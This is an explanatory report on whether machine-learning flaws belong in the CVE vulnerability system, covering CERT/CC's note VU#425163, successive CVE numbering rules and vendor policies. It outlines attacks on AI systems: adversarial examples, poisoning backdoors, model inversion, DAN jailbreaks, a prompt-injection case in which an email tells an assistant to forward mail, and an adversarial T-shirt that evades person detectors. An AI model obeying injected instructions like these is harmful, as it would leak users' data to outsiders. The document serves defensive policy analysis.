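# Are machine-learning flaws vulnerabilities? The analyses of the Software Engineering Institute and CERT/CC

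## What are vulnerabilities, weaknesses and fixes, and why did CERT/CC ask about machine learning?

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) is a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that works under contract to the US Department of Defense. Its CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) takes in reports of security holes in software and brings together the people who can fix them. CERT/CC has done this since 1988, and Carnegie Mellon calls it the world's first computer security incident response team. In 2020, researchers from CERT/CC and elsewhere in the SEI asked whether flaws in machine-learning models are security holes of the kind CERT/CC handles and, if so, who should fix them. Such a model can misread a road sign or reveal private data even when nobody made a mistake in its code.

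In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) conducted a thought experiment. They supposed that machine-learning flaws received the same public tracking numbers as ordinary software bugs, and asked what would change for everyone involved, from the person who finds a flaw to the person affected by it. Their answers assume the ordinary procedure for handling software bugs.

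### From a bug report to a patch

In a buffer overflow, a program reserves a fixed amount of memory for some input, does not check the input's length, and writes the excess over adjacent memory. An attacker who chooses the excess carefully can crash the program or, in bad cases, run commands on the machine. Spring and colleagues mention a buffer overflow in TensorFlow, a widely used library for building machine-learning models. Although it occurred in machine-learning software, it is an entirely conventional bug, caused by faulty code that a programmer can rewrite.

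Whoever finds such a bug usually reports it to the vendor, the company or project that maintains the software. If the vendor does not answer, or if many vendors use the same faulty component in their products, the finder can go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. The vendor checks the report, decides how urgent it is, and writes and tests a patch. Then the vendor, the finder and sometimes the coordinator publish the details, and everyone who runs the software has to install the new version. Security people call this process coordinated vulnerability disclosure. CERT/CC explains in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) that the patch comes before the announcement because announcing a vulnerability without a fix can give attackers an advantage until a fix is available.

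At some point the bug gets a public number. The one in TensorFlow is CVE-2018-10055. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a program that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors and that the non-profit MITRE Corporation led when Spring and colleagues wrote. The program aims to give each vulnerability one name, so that a vendor and a hospital's system administrator can be certain they mean the same bug. MITRE authorised other organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), to assign numbers, and CERT/CC is one of them. There were about 120 CNAs in 2020. CISA counted 453 in 2025, and the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) put the total above 500 in May 2026.

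Most numbered bugs also get a severity score between 0 and 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by an international association of incident-response teams. An overflow that lets anyone on the internet take control of the machine scores near the top, well above one that only logged-in users can trigger and that just crashes the program. The identifying number and the score come from separate organisations, though people tend to confuse the two.

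CERT/CC also publishes its own notes, under numbers that begin with "VU#". Many describe a single CVE entry. Others deal with problems outside the CVE program, and CERT/CC's 2020 note on machine learning, VU#425163, has no CVE identifier.

Spring and colleagues call installing a patch a fix, or remediation, because it removes the vulnerable code. Retiring the vulnerable system also counts. A mitigation leaves the vulnerable code in place but reduces the impact. Their examples are splitting up a network so that an intruder cannot get far and filtering the traffic that reaches the machine, both of which also make an attack harder to carry out. Administrators use both remediation and mitigation all the time, often starting with a mitigation because the patch is not ready. Spring and colleagues expected the same mixture for machine learning. But the code of a trained model may be fine, so it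 is much less obvious what "removing the vulnerable code" would mean.

### What makes something a vulnerability

*Vulnerability*, a page of CERT/CC's disclosure guide, defines a vulnerability as any set of conditions or behaviours that permits "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". A security policy here is a rule about what a system must and must not allow, and it need not be written down. For example, one bank customer should not be able to see another's balance, even if the bank has no written rule against it.

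Under CERT/CC's definition, a vulnerability need not come from a mistake in the code. CERT/CC lists software defects among the possible causes, along with configuration and design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems, and changes in the environment. As an example of environmental change, Allen Householder, a co-author of the 2020 paper, has argued that buildings had no aeroplane-related vulnerabilities before there were aeroplanes. Spring and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a classifier that misreads a stop sign with stickers on it, which was not vulnerable in any interesting sense until people put such classifiers into self-driving cars. The same model may therefore be vulnerable in one deployment and harmless in another, which fits poorly with a procedure that assigns vulnerability numbers to products.

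This definition is broad enough to include machine learning easily. If an attacker can choose what a face-recognition system outputs, some implicit policy has surely been violated. But almost any unwelcome output violates an implicit policy if the policy can be supplied afterwards. Spring and colleagues limit the scope by placing fairness, equity and stability outside security, as different qualities that a good system also needs. CERT/CC's working description is narrower and defines a vulnerability as an undesirable and probably unintended feature that lets an attacker do something they otherwise could not. On that reading, a vulnerability requires an attacker, so a model that is merely wrong much of the time does not qualify.

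A weakness is a type of mistake or design property that can lead to vulnerabilities. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), another MITRE catalogue, arranges these types in a hierarchy under ten broad headings. "Buffer overflow" is a weakness, while the overflow in particular versions of TensorFlow is a vulnerability. The distinction is not clear-cut. Spring and colleagues found MITRE inconsistent in its use of "weakness", and they could not tell from the CWE specification whether faulty code that no attacker can reach counts as one. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does not clarify the distinction, since it defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone could exploit.

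### Two scales

Spring and colleagues sort vulnerabilities along two independent scales. The first is how specific the finding is. The narrowest level is the instance. If version X of a program has a bug, a particular computer running version X has an instance of that bug. The middle level is the product, meaning every copy of version X, and CVE identifiers and CERT/CC's notes normally apply at this level. The broadest level consists of categories, such as the CWE entries.

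The other scale measures how abstract the vulnerable thing is, and has four levels.

- Configuration. An administrator accidentally lets every user of a Linux machine write to the directory that holds its basic system programs, so any user can swap one of them for a malicious copy. There is nothing wrong with the software, only with how somebody set it up.
- Implementation. This is the program as the vendor ships it, and the buffer overflow belongs here. Vendors describe such a bug by version number ("3.2.9 and earlier").
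- Protocol. Programs that talk to each other follow an agreed set of rules, and the rules may be at fault. CVE-2014-3566 is a flaw in an old member of the family of protocols, now known as TLS, that encrypts web traffic. Every program that follows a faulty protocol faithfully has the fault too, so the people who wrote the rules must change them, and then all the programs must change as well.
- Algorithm. MD5 condenses a file into a short fingerprint. Cryptographers learned to make two different files with the same fingerprint, known as a collision, and the fingerprint then no longer proves which file one has. That weakness has the number CVE-2004-2761, and protocols that relied on MD5 inherited it, together with all their implementations.

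Because the scales are independent, a single server that still uses MD5 is an instance of an algorithm vulnerability. Spring and colleagues concede that putting algorithms above protocols is an accident of history. Network engineers built protocols out of cryptographic algorithms and treated the algorithms as the part they could trust.

When they wrote, very little had happened on the top level for years. They thought the last algorithm vulnerability that vulnerability managers had to deal with was probably the practical attack on MD5 in 2008. Machine learning also belongs largely on the top level, but the MD5 precedent fits it imperfectly. Engineers who gave up MD5 could move to other fingerprint functions, but in VU#425163 CERT/CC said it was "currently unaware of a specific practical solution" and recommended ways to make attacks harder.

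### Why the number matters

A vulnerability without a CVE identifier is still a vulnerability, but far fewer people will act on it. Every entry in NIST's National Vulnerability Database needs an identifier. Spring and colleagues wrote in 2020 that when federal rules required civilian agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, people usually took "known" to mean "in the database". In practice, then, the agencies had to patch only vulnerabilities with CVE identifiers.

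Commercial scanning tools have a similar effect. A scanner detects that a web server runs version 2.2.31 of Apache, looks that version up, and returns CVE-2017-9788 with the advice to upgrade. It doesn't need to test for the bug itself. If a flaw has no identifier, the scanner has nothing to look up. Spring and colleagues concluded that identifiers drive the work more than vulnerabilities do.

They also noted an exception that is more relevant to machine learning than they suggested. People who run websites work largely from CWE and from the OWASP Top 10, a list of the most serious risks to web applications. Nine of the ten categories in the edition they used would not normally lead to a CVE identifier, which means that website operators have organised their security work without an identifier for each flaw.

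CNAs and MITRE had filled about 140,000 CVE entries by August 2020, compared with about 1,500 in the first year, 1999. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reported on a CISA white paper about the quality of the records at a time when their number was surging. Outside experts were sceptical, partly because CISA had not dealt with the identifiers for software products, and a scanner has to identify a product exactly to look up its records.

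### How a trained model goes wrong

The models are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. To train a model to sort photographs of road signs, for example, developers run it on photographs whose correct labels they already know, and use a formula called the loss function to measure how far off its outputs are. They then calculate whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would reduce the loss, move every parameter a little in the better direction, and repeat this many thousands of times. This procedure is called gradient descent, and it is an algorithm in the sense of the second scale. It produces a file of numbers, the model object, which a company can copy, sell or build into a car.

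CERT/CC wrote this down formally in VU#425163. Let $x$ be the photograph and $y$ its correct label, $f$ the function with parameters $\theta$, and $L$ the loss. Training looks for

$$\theta_\star = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\, L\big(f(\theta,x),\,y\big),$$

the parameters with the lowest average loss. For a neural network the true minimum is often out of computational reach, and developers settle for a good-enough approximation, $\hat\theta$. Nowhere in all this does anyone state what a stop sign is. The parameters end up reflecting whatever regularities in the photographs bring the loss down, and some of those regularities may mean nothing to a human eye.

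An attacker can exploit this with an adversarial example, an input altered so that the model gives a wrong output, often one of the attacker's choosing. In CERT/CC's notation, the attacker starts with a photograph $x$ that the model labels correctly and finds another, $x'$, that differs from it by less than some amount $\epsilon$ but gets a different label $y'$. One way to find $x'$ is to reverse the training procedure by keeping the parameters fixed and adjusting the picture to increase the loss. CERT/CC calls $\epsilon$ arbitrary, which is too strong if taken literally, because a small enough change to a clearly classified picture will not change its label. In practice, though, a change too slight for a person to notice is often enough. In the best-known case, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy added faint noise to a picture of a panda, and the model labelled the result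 "gibbon".

Spring and colleagues doubted that invisible changes matter much outside the laboratory. Researchers study small changes because the mathematics is tractable, but an attacker who can alter part of a file can usually alter all of it, and has no reason to keep the changes small. They thought physical attacks were more realistic. CERT/CC's examples are spectacle frames that make a face-recognition system name the wrong person, and stickers on the road that made a Tesla change lanes on a closed course in 2019. An attacker doesn't need a copy of the model, since being able to send it inputs and see the outputs can be enough. The attacks that CERT/CC knew of in 2020 took from seconds to weeks on ordinary computers.

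A teaching script from the Software Engineering Institute (2023) groups attacks by whether the adversary forces a system to "learn the wrong thing, do the wrong thing, or reveal the wrong thing". The panda is an example of doing the wrong thing.

In a poisoning attack, attackers tamper with a model's training to make it learn the wrong thing. They might add photographs of stop signs with a certain sticker to the training data, labeled "speed limit". The trained model then reads ordinary stop signs correctly but misreads any with the sticker. The error looks just like one caused by an adversarial example. Developers can fix a poisoned model by retraining it on clean data, but even a model trained only on clean data is open to adversarial examples.

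Training-data leakage is the main way a model reveals the wrong thing. In a model inversion attack on a face-recognition system, the attacker starts with random noise and adjusts it to raise the model's confidence in one particular identity, until the noise resembles a face. Human observers matched the recovered faces to the original person more than 80% of the time, according to the script. Leaks from language models can be more direct, since the model may reproduce a passage of its training text. The SEI puts model extraction under the same heading. In that attack, the attacker sends enough queries to build a working copy of a model that its owner meant to keep private.

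Two more behaviours occur in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which became a mass product only after the 2020 paper. Developers train these models on vast amounts of text, then train them further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. One family of jailbreaks told the model to play a character called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". According to AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?*, OpenAI patched many of these prompts and users kept finding variants, though breaking these systems has since become much harder.

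In a prompt injection, a model follows instructions in text from an untrusted source as if they came from its user or operator. For instance, someone asks an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward the rest to a stranger. The attacker is an outsider working against a user who has done nothing unusual, whereas in a jailbreak the user works against the developer's rules. This difference matters under CERT/CC's definition because everyone would agree that sending private mail to a stranger breaks a security policy, but people still argue over whether a developer's rule about acceptable content is a security policy.

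### Three labels, and who has to act

All of these behaviours could reasonably go under more than one label. If misclassification by a road-sign model is a vulnerability in a product, the vendor should fix it, and a CNA can give it a number so that users hear about it. If it is a weakness, it belongs in a catalogue where designers can learn to avoid it, and nobody in particular has to write a patch. If it is a limit of the technique, there is no defect to report, and whoever chose to use the model where attackers could reach it is responsible.

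CERT/CC had run into this in its own work. It described the flaw in VU#425163 as a vulnerability in the algorithm but had nobody to send the report to, and the note records that it notified no vendors. In the current web edition of its disclosure guide, CERT/CC considers who could receive such a report. The people who devised gradient descent could write another paper, but that would not fix anything already in use. Developers of products that contain models trained with it could do more, but outsiders mostly cannot tell which products those are.

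Spring and colleagues also asked because researchers had published more than 1,900 papers on attacks of this kind since 2014 but had no clear channel to the people who run the systems. Those people already organise their daily work around CVE identifiers. Identifiers for machine-learning flaws might therefore give the two groups a shared way to refer to each flaw, even while they still used terms like "threat model" in different senses.

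The labels are still unsettled. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) counts 31 classes of vulnerability in generative AI, most of them fundamentally unlike traditional software flaws. The companies that receive vulnerability reports use the term more narrowly. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found low acceptance for jailbreaks (27%) and hallucinations (17%), and somewhat higher acceptance for harmful or unsafe outputs (45%). About 44% of the vendors did not mention AI in their policies.

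The SEI's own work on the question runs as follows:

- 2019: The SEI publishes a technical report on how to evaluate machine-learning tools for cybersecurity.
- 2020: CERT/CC issues VU#425163 in March, and Spring and colleagues present their thought experiment at a workshop in October.
- 2023: In November the Software Engineering Institute announces its AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT).
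- 2026: In July a group that SEI staff advised releases FLARE-AI, an open-source system for reporting AI flaws; Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes its link to CERT/CC's own reporting platform.

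## Do the CVE rules allow an identifier for a flaw in a learning algorithm?

CERT/CC published VU#425163 on 19 March 2020, two weeks after a new edition of the rules for CVE Numbering Authorities took effect. CERT/CC wrote that gradient descent itself lets attackers force misclassifications, so the claim covers every neural network trained that way, regardless of who built it.

As a CNA, CERT/CC could have tried to assign this flaw a CVE identifier, but it didn't. Later that year, Spring and three colleagues examined the rules to see whether an assignment would have been justified. Three of the four had also written the note. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Rules* (2020) cover what a vulnerability is, how many there are, whether the CNA has authority over them, and what else an assignment requires. In the rules, "must" means an obligation, "should" a recommendation and "may"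 a permission, and much of the argument depends on which of them applies.

### Is it a vulnerability?

In 2020 the CVE Program had no strict definition of a vulnerability and left most decisions to the CNA. It listed three criteria, and an issue had to meet only one to qualify.

Under rule 7.1.1, if the owner of a product considers something a vulnerability, every CNA must treat it as one. For protocols and some algorithms, the body that maintains the specification counts as the owner. MD5 has a specification published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, but gradient descent has no such body. The basic version for training neural networks dates from the late 1980s, and there are many variants. Spring and colleagues thought that the researchers who wrote the original paper came closest to being a vendor, but it seemed odd to make them responsible for maintenance. They didn't consider this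 a big problem, since people also find vulnerabilities in software that its makers have abandoned. The comparison is imperfect, because an abandoned program still has a name and version numbers. But they were right that the lack of an owner doesn't settle whether a flaw can get an identifier, since CERT/CC could still rely on one of the other two rules.

Under Rule 7.1.2, a CNA that determines that an issue violates a product's security policy should treat the issue as a vulnerability. The policy is hard to identify. Spring and colleagues proposed using the error rate that a classifier's users are prepared to accept as the policy. An attacker can violate it by feeding the classifier otherwise rare inputs that push its errors above that rate. For models that predict a number instead of a label, the policy could be a tolerance on the prediction. Spring and colleagues admitted that security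 analysts find policies stated as probabilities hard to reason about.

There is a more serious problem, which is that an error rate is usually a quality target. Suppose a developer promises that a road-sign classifier will get at most a share $\alpha$ of its inputs wrong:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[f(\hat\theta,x)\neq y\big]\le\alpha,$$

where $D$ is the mix of signs that the developer expects cars to meet. Let $\alpha$ be one in a thousand. Someone then puts stickers on a single stop sign, and every car with this classifier misreads it. The developer's promise still holds, because signs with such stickers hardly ever occur in $D$ and the classifier reads all other signs as well as before. To call the attack a violation, we have to extend the promise to inputs that an attacker picks. It then becomes a rule that nobody may push the error above $\alpha$ on purpose. That is a security policy,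 but it isn't the one the developer measured, and if CERT/CC is right about gradient descent, no developer could keep it.

In some products, a model's error rate is also a measure of security. A phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner's face has to keep strangers out, and the share it lets in measures how well it does that. Spring and colleagues mention CVE-2019-8760, a vulnerability in Apple's Face ID that Apple fixed by improving its machine-learning models. The security policy and its owner are obvious in this case, but the policy belongs to the phone. Gradient descent doesn't classify anything, so it has no acceptable error rate of its own. The argument from error rates works for particular products, but attributing the flaw to the algorithm takes a further step.

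Rule 7.1.3, the most permissive, lets a CNA accept a report of a new vulnerability that has a negative impact. The breadth of VU#425163 makes it easier to meet this condition. Many systems that use gradient descent would suffer no security harm from a misclassification, but if all of them are open to attack, some probably will. CERT/CC gives the example of speech recognition, where an attacker who chooses the audio clip can also choose the text the system produces from it. Another example is a variation on the stickers that misled a Tesla, in which an attacker projects images onto the road, for instance from a drone.

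Spring and colleagues based their case on 7.1.2, 7.1.3 and the CNA's discretion. The error-rate argument is hard to apply to the algorithm, so their case depends mostly on 7.1.3. The 2020 rules clearly permitted CERT/CC to call the flaw a vulnerability, but it's less clear that they recommended doing so.

### One identifier or one for every product?

The CVE Program counts vulnerabilities by what people can fix separately. The program's draft *CVE Counting* (2016) proposed this method to replace counting by type of vulnerability. In the 2020 rules, a vulnerability is independently fixable if someone can fix it without also fixing any other reported vulnerability. Buffer overflows in two different web browsers get separate identifiers because patching one does not fix the other. The same bug in several versions of one browser gets a single identifier. Two errors also share an identifier if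 one depends on the other, as when a buffer overflow happens only after a number has grown too large for its storage.

Products that contain the same faulty code also share an identifier, under rule 7.2.4, while products without common code get different ones. Spring and colleagues set this rule aside. Two programs can implement the same algorithm, and have the same flaw, without a line of code in common. They turned to rule 7.2.5, for products that are vulnerable because they use the functionality or specification of something else. It has three outcomes:

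- If there is a secure way to use the specification, each vulnerable implementation gets its own identifier (7.2.5.a).
- If there is no secure way, a single identifier covers them all (7.2.5.b).
- If the CNA is uncertain, it should assign separate identifiers (7.2.5.c).

Floating-point arithmetic is an example of the first. Computers store most fractions only approximately, and careless programs have turned the resulting errors into vulnerabilities such as CVE-2006-6499. But programmers know how to handle these numbers safely, and a secure coding standard for C explains how, so the fault lies with each careless program. Careful programming doesn't help with MD5, because the specification fixes the output. Even a perfect implementation produces the same collisions, and the algorithm has one identifier, CVE-2004-2761. Nobody knew a secure way to train a model with gradient descent, so Spring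 and colleagues grouped it with MD5 and concluded that 7.2.5.b required exactly one identifier for it.

This is the weakest step in the argument. Rule 7.2.5.b applies only if there is "no option" for secure use, whereas Spring and colleagues established that there was no known method. A CNA that considers the question open should follow 7.2.5.c and assign many identifiers.

The answer also depends on what counts as secure use. MD5 is still good for detecting accidental damage to a file in transit. Likewise, an attacker cannot reach a model that sorts only a company's own photographs. Elsewhere in the paper, Spring and colleagues accept that a vulnerable algorithm may be usable without exposing its vulnerabilities. If keeping attackers away from the model is a secure way to use gradient descent, the floating-point precedent applies, and each exposed product should get its own identifier.

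They also misdescribe rule 7.2.1 as a ban on duplicate assignments. The rule actually forbids a CNA to give one identifier to several independently fixable vulnerabilities. That could count against them, since a developer can make one model harder to attack by training it on adversarial examples, without changing anybody else's model. CERT/CC would answer that such training makes attacks much more difficult but doesn't guarantee safety, so it isn't a fix. That is fair, but it means the case for a single identifier holds only as long as nobody can repair an individual model.

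### Scope, publicity and the form to fill in

A CNA can assign CVE identifiers only to vulnerabilities within its scope. CERT/CC's scope covers those it coordinates, and Spring and colleagues counted VU#425163 as one of them. CERT/CC did handle the issue as a coordinator, though one could object that it had notified no vendors and so had little to coordinate.

The other requirements were easier to meet. CERT/CC had already made the flaw public, and no earlier CVE identifier covered it. Rule 7.4.5 would have prevented CERT/CC from assigning an identifier to a flaw in another organisation's service if customers had no control over it. This would have excluded many models that run only on their developer's servers, but customers also run many models themselves. Anyone can obtain and use gradient descent, so the recommendation against assigning identifiers to products that aren't publicly available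 did not rule one out. Under rule 7.4.8, CNAs should not consider factors outside the rules. Spring and colleagues concluded that VU#425163 deserved a CVE identifier.

They did not test the requirements for the CVE entry. Rules 8.1.1 and 8.1.2 required it to name an affected product and the affected or fixed versions. MD5 at least has a numbered specification. Gradient descent has variants but no official versions, and CERT/CC had no easy way to list the products that depend on it. An entry for "stochastic gradient descent, all versions" might have met the requirements, but it would have given an administrator very little help in deciding which machines to check.

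### Why CERT/CC's analysts disagreed

When Spring and colleagues discussed the result with CERT/CC's analysts, several people, including some of the authors, still thought that VU#425163 belonged in a catalogue of weaknesses such as CWE. One recurring concern was that nobody owns the algorithm. They looked to patents for guidance. A company can patent a specific model for a specific purpose, but not an algorithm like logistic regression. Yet something that nobody can patent may still have an owner for CVE purposes if a standards body specifies it. They could not resolve the question of ownership to their satisfaction. The CVE rules don't require an owner, so the lack of one is a practical concern that doesn't disqualify the flaw.

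The analysts also noted that some models are much easier for attackers to reach than others, so knowing that a product contains a model trained by gradient descent doesn't tell you whether anyone can exploit it. The same is true of ordinary bugs, though. A vulnerable web server keeps its CVE identifier even if a company runs it where no outsider can connect. The difference is that the company can find out whether it runs that web server. The CVE Program has since given the analysts' point some weight in a narrower setting. Under its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, which is for AI companies that find bugs in other people's software, participants should not assign an identifier when the exposed set-up lacks real-world security relevance.

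Their last concern was that staff would have a deadline and no patch to install. Many organisations require staff to fix known vulnerabilities promptly, and the only known remedy for VU#425163 was defence in depth, meaning layers of protection around the model. Under rule 7.4.8, however, a CNA should not have considered this. The objection is to how organisations use identifiers rather than to the identifiers themselves. Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security made a similar distinction at a forum in July 2026. According to notes from the CVE Program (2026), he described CVE as a naming system whose growth doesn't by itself show that vulnerabilities have become unmanageable.

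The CVE rules favoured an identifier, but at least some professional analysts saw the flaw as a weakness. Spring and colleagues did not decide whether the rules or the analysts' intuitions should change.

### The same test under the 2026 rules

Version 4.0 of the CVE rules replaced the 2020 edition on 8 August 2024, as the CVE Program (2024) announced to its CNAs. The CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024* (2024) describe the new rules as agnostic about the type of technology and as letting CNAs keep their discretion over what receives an identifier. The current edition, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on 25 August 2026. It doesn't apply retroactively to existing assignments, but VU#425163 never received a CVE identifier, so a CNA considering it today would use the new text.

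| Step | 2020 rules | 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a vulnerability | No strict definition | A two-part definition (4.1) |
| The owner calls it a vulnerability | CNAs must agree | CNAs should agree (4.1.1) |
| A specification has no secure use | One identifier | One identifier (4.2.14) |
| No fix is available | No separate assignment rule | CNAs should assign anyway (4.2.7) |
| The CNA can't reach a clear decision | Mostly the CNA's discretion | CNAs should err towards assignment (4.4.3) |
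| Content of the record | Product name and versions | At least one identified product (5.1.3) |

The definition now has two halves, separated by a semicolon. The first describes an instance of a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second is almost word for word CERT/CC's definition. It isn't clear whether an issue has to satisfy both. VU#425163 fits the second half fairly easily, though the same doubts remain about whose policy is at stake. The first half better supports the dissenting analysts, who thought the note described a general weakness and not an instance of one in a product.

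The CVE Program does accept vulnerabilities in algorithms. In rule 4.1.13, it cites CVE-2004-2761, the identifier for MD5, as an example of how changes over time can create new vulnerabilities, because faster computers made MD5 insecure. Spring and colleagues had made a similar point about stop signs and self-driving cars. The rule permits but does not require CNAs to recognise such changes, but the rules now include the precedent that Spring and colleagues relied on.

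Under Rule 4.1.6, however, getting past an inherently imperfect detection technique should not count as a vulnerability. If new malware evades a virus scanner, for instance, that alone doesn't make the scanner vulnerable. Many models trained by gradient descent are detectors of this kind, and CERT/CC had singled out security tools as especially exposed because they exist to examine attackers' inputs. There is an exception for techniques that are fundamentally ineffective. CERT/CC did write that an adversary who can interact with this type of algorithm can always fool it, but a malware detector that takes effort to evade may still stop most malware, so it would be strange to call it ineffective. The rule gives a CNA no good reason to dismiss flaws in speech recognition or lane-keeping, because those systems aren't meant to detect attacks.

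A car maker might instead cite rule 4.1.4, which generally excludes physical attacks unless the product has a feature or policy that defends against them. The CVE Program's examples are theft, damage and access to hardware such as a processor or memory. A sticker on the road touches nothing inside the car, so the rule probably doesn't cover it.

Other changes make an identifier easier to justify. Under rule 4.2.3, a CNA must not base its decision solely on the type of technology, and artificial intelligence and machine learning are among the examples, so a CNA can't reject a flaw simply because it is in a model. CNAs should also assign identifiers whether or not a fix exists. Under rule 4.4.3, a CNA that has made a reasonable effort and still can't decide should assign an identifier, so that people can at least discuss the "vulnerability-like" issue. The disagreement at CERT/CC in 2020 looks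 very much like such a case.

The counting rules and the doubts about them are nearly the same as before. A CNA must still assign a single identifier if a specification cannot be used securely, and should still assign separate identifiers if the CNA is uncertain.

The record is still awkward to write because it must identify at least one product as affected or possibly affected. The CNA can't avoid this by issuing an identifier alone, because it must publish a record within 72 hours of disclosing the identifier. It helps that version numbers are no longer strictly compulsory, but the CNA still has to name a product. If it names a particular company's product, the record starts to describe that product. If it names gradient descent, it has to treat a mathematical procedure with no supplier as the product.

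The rules still allow the 2020 result, so a CNA could defend an identifier for VU#425163 today. If its staff were as divided as CERT/CC's, the rules would favour assigning one, but they don't require this of a CNA that has firmly concluded that the flaw is a weakness. The rules are also much easier to apply when the CNA can point to a product and describe what an attacker can do to it.

### What the CVE Program and vendors number now

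Specialists in AI and vulnerabilities formed the CVE Program's working group on AI in August 2024, according to *No CVE, No Problem*, an article by the security company Zafran. In January 2025 the CVE Program (2025) recorded that the group's survey about assignments had produced "surprisingly mixed results". The group was also still working out how to distinguish a model from a system, an architecture and a set of parameters. On 19 February the CVE Program (2025) noted that the group had published a blog post the day before and was seeking comments from CNAs and others working on AI.

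By October the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products that contain AI. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) show that the playbook covered prompt injection and bugs in the code that loads a stored model, and that the group believed most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. Board members still wanted more precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits. The 2026 rules contain no special test for AI, so a CNA must decide these cases under the general rules.

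In CVE-2024-3303, for example, an attacker could use prompt injection to obtain the contents of a private issue, an entry in a project's tracker, from GitLab, a software development platform. The record, as reproduced by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists the affected versions, beginning with 16.0, and the releases that fix the problem. Disclosing private data to an outsider plainly violates a security policy. GitLab's users could upgrade, and nobody had to decide whether the language model itself was defective.

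The chipmaker NVIDIA argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that identifiers should normally go to the software around a model. A model fooled by an adversarial input is still doing what its parameters make it do, in NVIDIA's view, and the failure lies in an application that doesn't control access or detect malicious queries. NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, in which a website passes a visitor's text to its database as part of a command. The database works as designed, and the website is at fault. NVIDIA thinks a model should get an identifier only if it fails at its intended function in a way that breaks a security property, and if the problem is specific enough to that model for the identifier to help users fix it. Its one likely exception is deliberate poisoning, which leaves a backdoor in a particular file of weights.

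The argument has some force against an identifier for all of gradient descent, because an administrator who learns that every neural network has a certain flaw still doesn't know what to do about it. But NVIDIA's tests are stricter than the rules. NVIDIA describes CVE identifiers as being for discrete, fixable weaknesses, while the CVE Program recommends assigning them even when there is no fix. NVIDIA's requirement that a flaw be unique to one model is also hard to reconcile with MD5, where a single identifier covers a flaw that all implementations share. The comparison with SQL injection fails as well, because a web programmer can reliably keep a visitor's text separate from the database command. CERT/CC knew of no equivalent for adversarial examples, and warned that filtering the data beforehand doesn't work against an adversary who knows about the filter.

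OpenAI, which is itself a CNA, published an assignment policy in November 2025 that excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses and directs people to report them through separate safety channels (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI also generally doesn't reserve identifiers for problems on its own servers. The policy doesn't obviously conflict with the ban on deciding by technology alone, since OpenAI assigns identifiers to conventional security flaws in its AI products and excludes model safety issues because of the kind of behaviour involved.

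A refusal like this need not be final. The CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the supplier, gets the first opportunity to assign an identifier. If it has documented in advance that it won't, and the flaw is already public, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs. The Root must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if it is, must direct another CNA to assign the identifier. Someone who has published a jailbreak could therefore ask a Root to consider it, though the Root might well agree with OpenAI.

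Gradient descent has no supplier to ask first. Daniel Larson of CISA described a milder version of this problem at the July 2026 forum, saying that AI tools now find vulnerabilities in abandoned projects and that it may be unclear who should assign the identifiers. The participants supported further work on the CVE process but reached no clear consensus on how far the program should change.

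## What would numbering algorithms or trained models change in practice?

A CNA that decides to number a machine-learning flaw must also choose what to attach the number to. Spring and colleagues used thought experiments to explore what they called two of the more extreme options. In the first, the algorithm gets the identifier, as it would have if CERT/CC had assigned one for VU#425163. In the second, trained models get identifiers but algorithms do not. They left open whether the training data or the software that builds the model would be a better choice.

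A trained model is much closer than an algorithm to what CVE records usually describe. It is a file with a version, people may use it for years, and an attacker can exploit it once someone puts it in a camera or a car.

### A T-shirt that hides its wearer

To consider models in detail, Spring and colleagues needed a flaw that outsiders could examine. They chose one from *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, in which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) designed a printed T-shirt pattern that makes object detectors overlook the wearer. Spring and colleagues gave this flaw the hypothetical identifier "CVE-tee".

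An object detector draws a box around each thing it finds in a picture and labels the box. Xu and colleagues attacked two popular detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2, in versions trained on COCO, a public set of photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object, including people. Cloth wrinkles as its wearer moves, which spoils a pattern designed to lie flat. So they filmed people walking around in shirts with a checkerboard print, measured how the squares shifted from frame to frame, and used the measurements to simulate wrinkles in any other pattern. For YOLOv2, they then solved (in slightly simplified form)

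$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}\big[s(x_i')\big]+\lambda\,g(\delta).$$

Here $\delta$ is the pattern, $x_i'$ is the $i$-th of $M$ video frames with the pattern pasted onto the shirt, and $s$ is the highest probability that the detector gives to any box labelled "person". The expectation averages over random wrinkles, lighting and viewing conditions. The term $g$ penalises patterns whose colours change abruptly, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. The solution is a fairly smooth pattern that keeps the detector's confidence low across many conditions.

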